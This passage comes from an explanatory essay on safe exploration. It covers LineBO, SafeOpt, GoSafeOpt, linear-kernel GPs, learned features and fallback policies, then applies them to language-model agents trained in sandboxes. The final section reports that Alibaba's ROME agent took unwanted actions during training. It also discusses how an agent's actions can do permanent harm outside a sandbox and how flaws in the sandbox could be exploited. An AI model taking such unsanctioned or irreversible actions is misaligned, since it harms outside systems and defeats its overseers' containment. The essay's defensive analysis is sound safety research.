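These calculations are pessimistic because they concern the whole space, and an agent may need only one safe route through it. Suppose every measurement certifies a ball of radius 0.5. To certify the whole unit cube, the agent needs at least 402 measurements in ten dimensions and about 10²⁴ in 45. But even in 45 dimensions, a corner is only 3.4 units from the centre, so the agent could reach it in seven straight steps of 0.5, although it is difficult to know which direction to take.

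Kirschner and colleagues build on this idea in the LineBO algorithm. It draws a line through the best point found so far, searches for the best point on that line, and then draws another line through the new point. The longest diagonal of the ten-dimensional grid above has 1,000 cells, compared with 10³⁰ for the whole grid. In the safe version, SafeOpt searches each line and keeps its safety guarantee there, under the same assumptions as before.

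How well LineBO works depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the function actually changes. This can be smaller than the number of settings, since a machine may have 40 settings, many of which have the same effects. If the lines are random, the bound on LineBO's error after K lines shrinks as K^(−2/(e−1)), where e is the effective dimension. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about 32 times as many lines if e is 4, 32,000 times as many if e is 10, and 10²² times as many if e is 45. LineBO can run without being given e, but the number of lines needed for this reduction still grows exponentially with e.

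Progress is faster near a good solution. If the function is bowl-shaped there and the kernel is squared exponential, the error bound grows only as d^(3/2), where d is the number of settings. Ten times as many settings then make the bound about 32 times as large.

LineBO searches along lines, so it can also miss safe routes. If the safe set is convex, a straight path to the best point always stays inside it. If the set is U-shaped, and the search starts in one arm while the best point is at the top of the other, the straight path leaves the safe set. Kirschner and colleagues note that SafeOpt can solve such problems where LineBO can fail, even in two dimensions. They think this matters little in practice if the region around the best point is safe.

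The method was tested on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Experts chose 5 to 40 settings for the algorithm to adjust. The safety constraint was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the scientists using the beam. The safe version met this constraint, and after about 15 minutes the pulse energy was higher than with the experts' previous setting.

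This is good but limited evidence that safe search can work with far more than three settings. The test left out the constraint on lost electrons because the monitors were unavailable, and the paper shows only a single run with 40 settings. Fiedler and colleagues also include Kirschner's work among the implementations that replaced the proved confidence intervals with heuristics, so searching along lines doesn't solve the problem of the norm. The laser can switch from one setting to another without travelling through a state space, so the test provides no evidence about returnability.

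*BOIDS* (2024) describes LineBO as uncompetitive in practice with recent high-dimensional methods for ordinary optimisation, and suggests that the random directions and the restriction to a line may be the cause. The paper's own algorithm chooses directions from the data. Fiedler and colleagues also avoid the grid, using a version of LoSBO for "moderately high-dimensional" problems. It keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee but still needs a valid Lipschitz constant.

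### Fewer parameters, simpler functions

Searching over a controller's settings also avoids a large state space. A robot arm may have many state variables but only a few controller settings. The algorithm tries a setting, observes a whole run and models safety as a function of the settings, so the GP doesn't depend on the size of the state space.

*GoSafe* (2021) extends this approach to safe settings not connected to the seed. It tries a new setting from a state from which a backup controller is known to recover, and the backup takes over if the run nears an unsafe state. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) makes the method more scalable. Its project page, *Globally safe model-free exploration*, describes it as the first provably safe algorithm that can find globally optimal policies for systems with high-dimensional state spaces, and reports experiments on a real robot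 arm.

This exception to the order of failure applies only to controllers with few parameters. Wendl and colleagues object that safe Bayesian optimisation is limited to a few parameters and typically ignores how one state leads to the next. Even the small neural network that Berkenkamp and colleagues trained for the pendulum has about 1,200 adjustable weights, and searching over those instead of the pendulum's two state variables would be much harder.

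A search over thousands of parameters is possible if the function is simple enough. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPs with a linear kernel on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions. After a geometric transformation of the inputs, this simple model matched the best existing methods. A linear kernel has a small information gain, at most (d/2) ln(1 + n/d) for n measurements in d dimensions, when input vectors have length at most 1 and λ = 1. For 45 dimensions and a million measurements, this bound is about 225. If every measurement were independent, the gain would be about 350,000.

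The experiments had no safety constraint, which limits what they show about safe exploration. An optimiser can use a crude model because a poor suggestion wastes only one trial, but a safety model has to be right about every option the agent tries. If the safety margin is a linear function of the inputs, the safe region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the model can't represent a crater with safe ground all around it. Transforming the inputs allows curved boundaries, but a model with so few degrees of freedom still can't describe hazards of arbitrary shape, so it is useful only if the designer has good reason to believe the real hazard is simple enough for it to represent.

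### Learned features and fallback policies

A machine with many measurements may still have simple motion. For example, the race car's 45 inputs cover only nine quantities. In SOOPER's image-based cart-pole task, the images contain 12,288 numbers, but four numbers describe the position and speed of the cart and the pole.

Vignola and colleagues show how such a reduction affects the information gain. Suppose a fixed function φ turns each state and action into a short list of features, and the kernel compares only those features. The gain then depends on the number of features, not the number of original inputs. With four features, the conditions on ν are those in the table's column for four dimensions, even if the robot has 45 sensors.

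The proof then requires the real motion to depend on the state and action only through those features, with a bounded norm. Engineers can justify this assumption when they know that two sensors measure the same thing. They can rarely justify it for features that a neural network learned from images. Such features make the learning problem smaller, but the network may have left out something that matters for safety, and the designer can't check whether it did.

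With a fallback policy, the agent also avoids the grid, because it checks only one recovery at a time. Simulating a recovery of 100 steps takes 100 evaluations of the model in any number of dimensions, though each evaluation takes longer for a more complex machine. A learned estimate like SOOPER's takes even less computation when the agent chooses an action. Avoiding the grid this way is the strongest counterargument to the grid calculation, and the results on the quadrotor with ten state variables support it.

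The reply addresses only the objection about computing time. PS2-RL still needs an exact model, and SOOPER still needs a model whose intervals contain the true motion. On a ten-dimensional problem, a grid-based check never finishes. Using a neural model and a fallback policy cuts the check to a fraction of a second, but nobody can prove that the model is accurate enough. If it isn't, the agent can pass the check and still crash.

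### States without a natural distance

Every certified radius requires a way to measure the distance between two states. Even Fiedler's LoSBO, which needs no norm bound, assumes a distance on the inputs and a known limit on how fast safety changes with that distance. Metres and degrees are obvious choices for a rover or a robot arm, but images and text have no equally good measure.

The obvious way to measure the distance between two images is to add up the differences between their pixels. This distance can be large between two equally safe states, because moving a camera slightly to one side may change almost every pixel. It can also be small between a safe state and a dangerous one, because a thin wire appearing in front of a drone changes only a few pixels.

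Text is worse because, in a common command language, one extra space can turn a command that deletes one folder into one that deletes the whole disk. If distance is the number of changed characters, the safety margin can fall from its highest value to below zero over a distance of 1. Any valid Lipschitz constant is then so large that knowing one command is safe certifies no other command, just as L = 32° per metre kept the rover on its starting squares.

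Distance between sentences can also be measured in a language model's internal representation, which can place sentences with similar meanings close together. But sentences with similar meanings can have different consequences, so the designer would need to prove a limit on how fast danger changes with this distance, for every text the agent might write. Testing pairs of sentences can show that a proposed limit is too low, but it can't prove that the limit holds for every text.

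### A language-model agent in a sandbox

Agents that write and run commands make this a practical problem. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how developers at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from the rest of a system. The developers reported that ROME took unwanted actions during training, so a sandbox doesn't remove the need to constrain what an agent does while it learns.

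Such an agent has several possible safe seeds. Doing nothing is usually safe but teaches the agent little. A short list of commands that only read files is more useful, provided the files contain no secrets the agent could later pass on. The pretrained model resembles SOOPER's prior policy, since it is already competent and often cautious. But SOOPER requires a prior policy that meets the cost limit under every plausible model of the environment, and the pretrained model's good behaviour in ordinary conversations doesn't establish that it would do so when it can run commands.

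Engineers can reset a sandbox more completely than they can reset a rover. They can save a copy of the sandbox before each episode and restore it exactly afterwards, so deleting every file does no lasting harm. The assumption that no mistake is permanent therefore holds inside the sandbox, but it fails outside. Restoring the copy doesn't recall a message sent to another computer, make a published password secret again or refund a payment. If the agent has network access, an action can do permanent harm outside the sandbox while everything inside looks normal.

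The agent lacks a metric, so it can't expand its seed as SafeOpt and SafeMDP do. Asking for help doesn't fully replace the metric, because the method of Plaut and colleagues also uses distance to decide when earlier advice applies. Without a trustworthy distance, the agent would have to ask before every new command.

Constrained fine-tuning limits an average, so it doesn't need a distance. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one network to predict which answers people find helpful and another to predict which they find harmful. It then uses Lagrangian training to increase the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Safe RLHF applies the deep constrained agent's approach to language, so the limit still permits occasional harmful answers, and the learned harm score may be wrong about unfamiliar ones.

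An agent that runs commands can do damage during training, whereas a chatbot's harmful answer may do none if nobody outside the laboratory reads it. The agent's outputs are actions, and keeping average harm low doesn't prevent a single irreversible action that affects systems outside the sandbox.

To prevent harmful requests, engineers can block all network traffic except to a list of approved addresses, whatever the agent writes. This works like a safety filter, and it doesn't depend on distance or on the size of the language model. It requires a sandbox with no flaws the agent could exploit, and approved addresses that can't forward harmful requests. The list is a safe seed that the agent can't enlarge. Even a million harmless uses of one approved address don't prove that a similar address is safe, so a person has to approve every addition.
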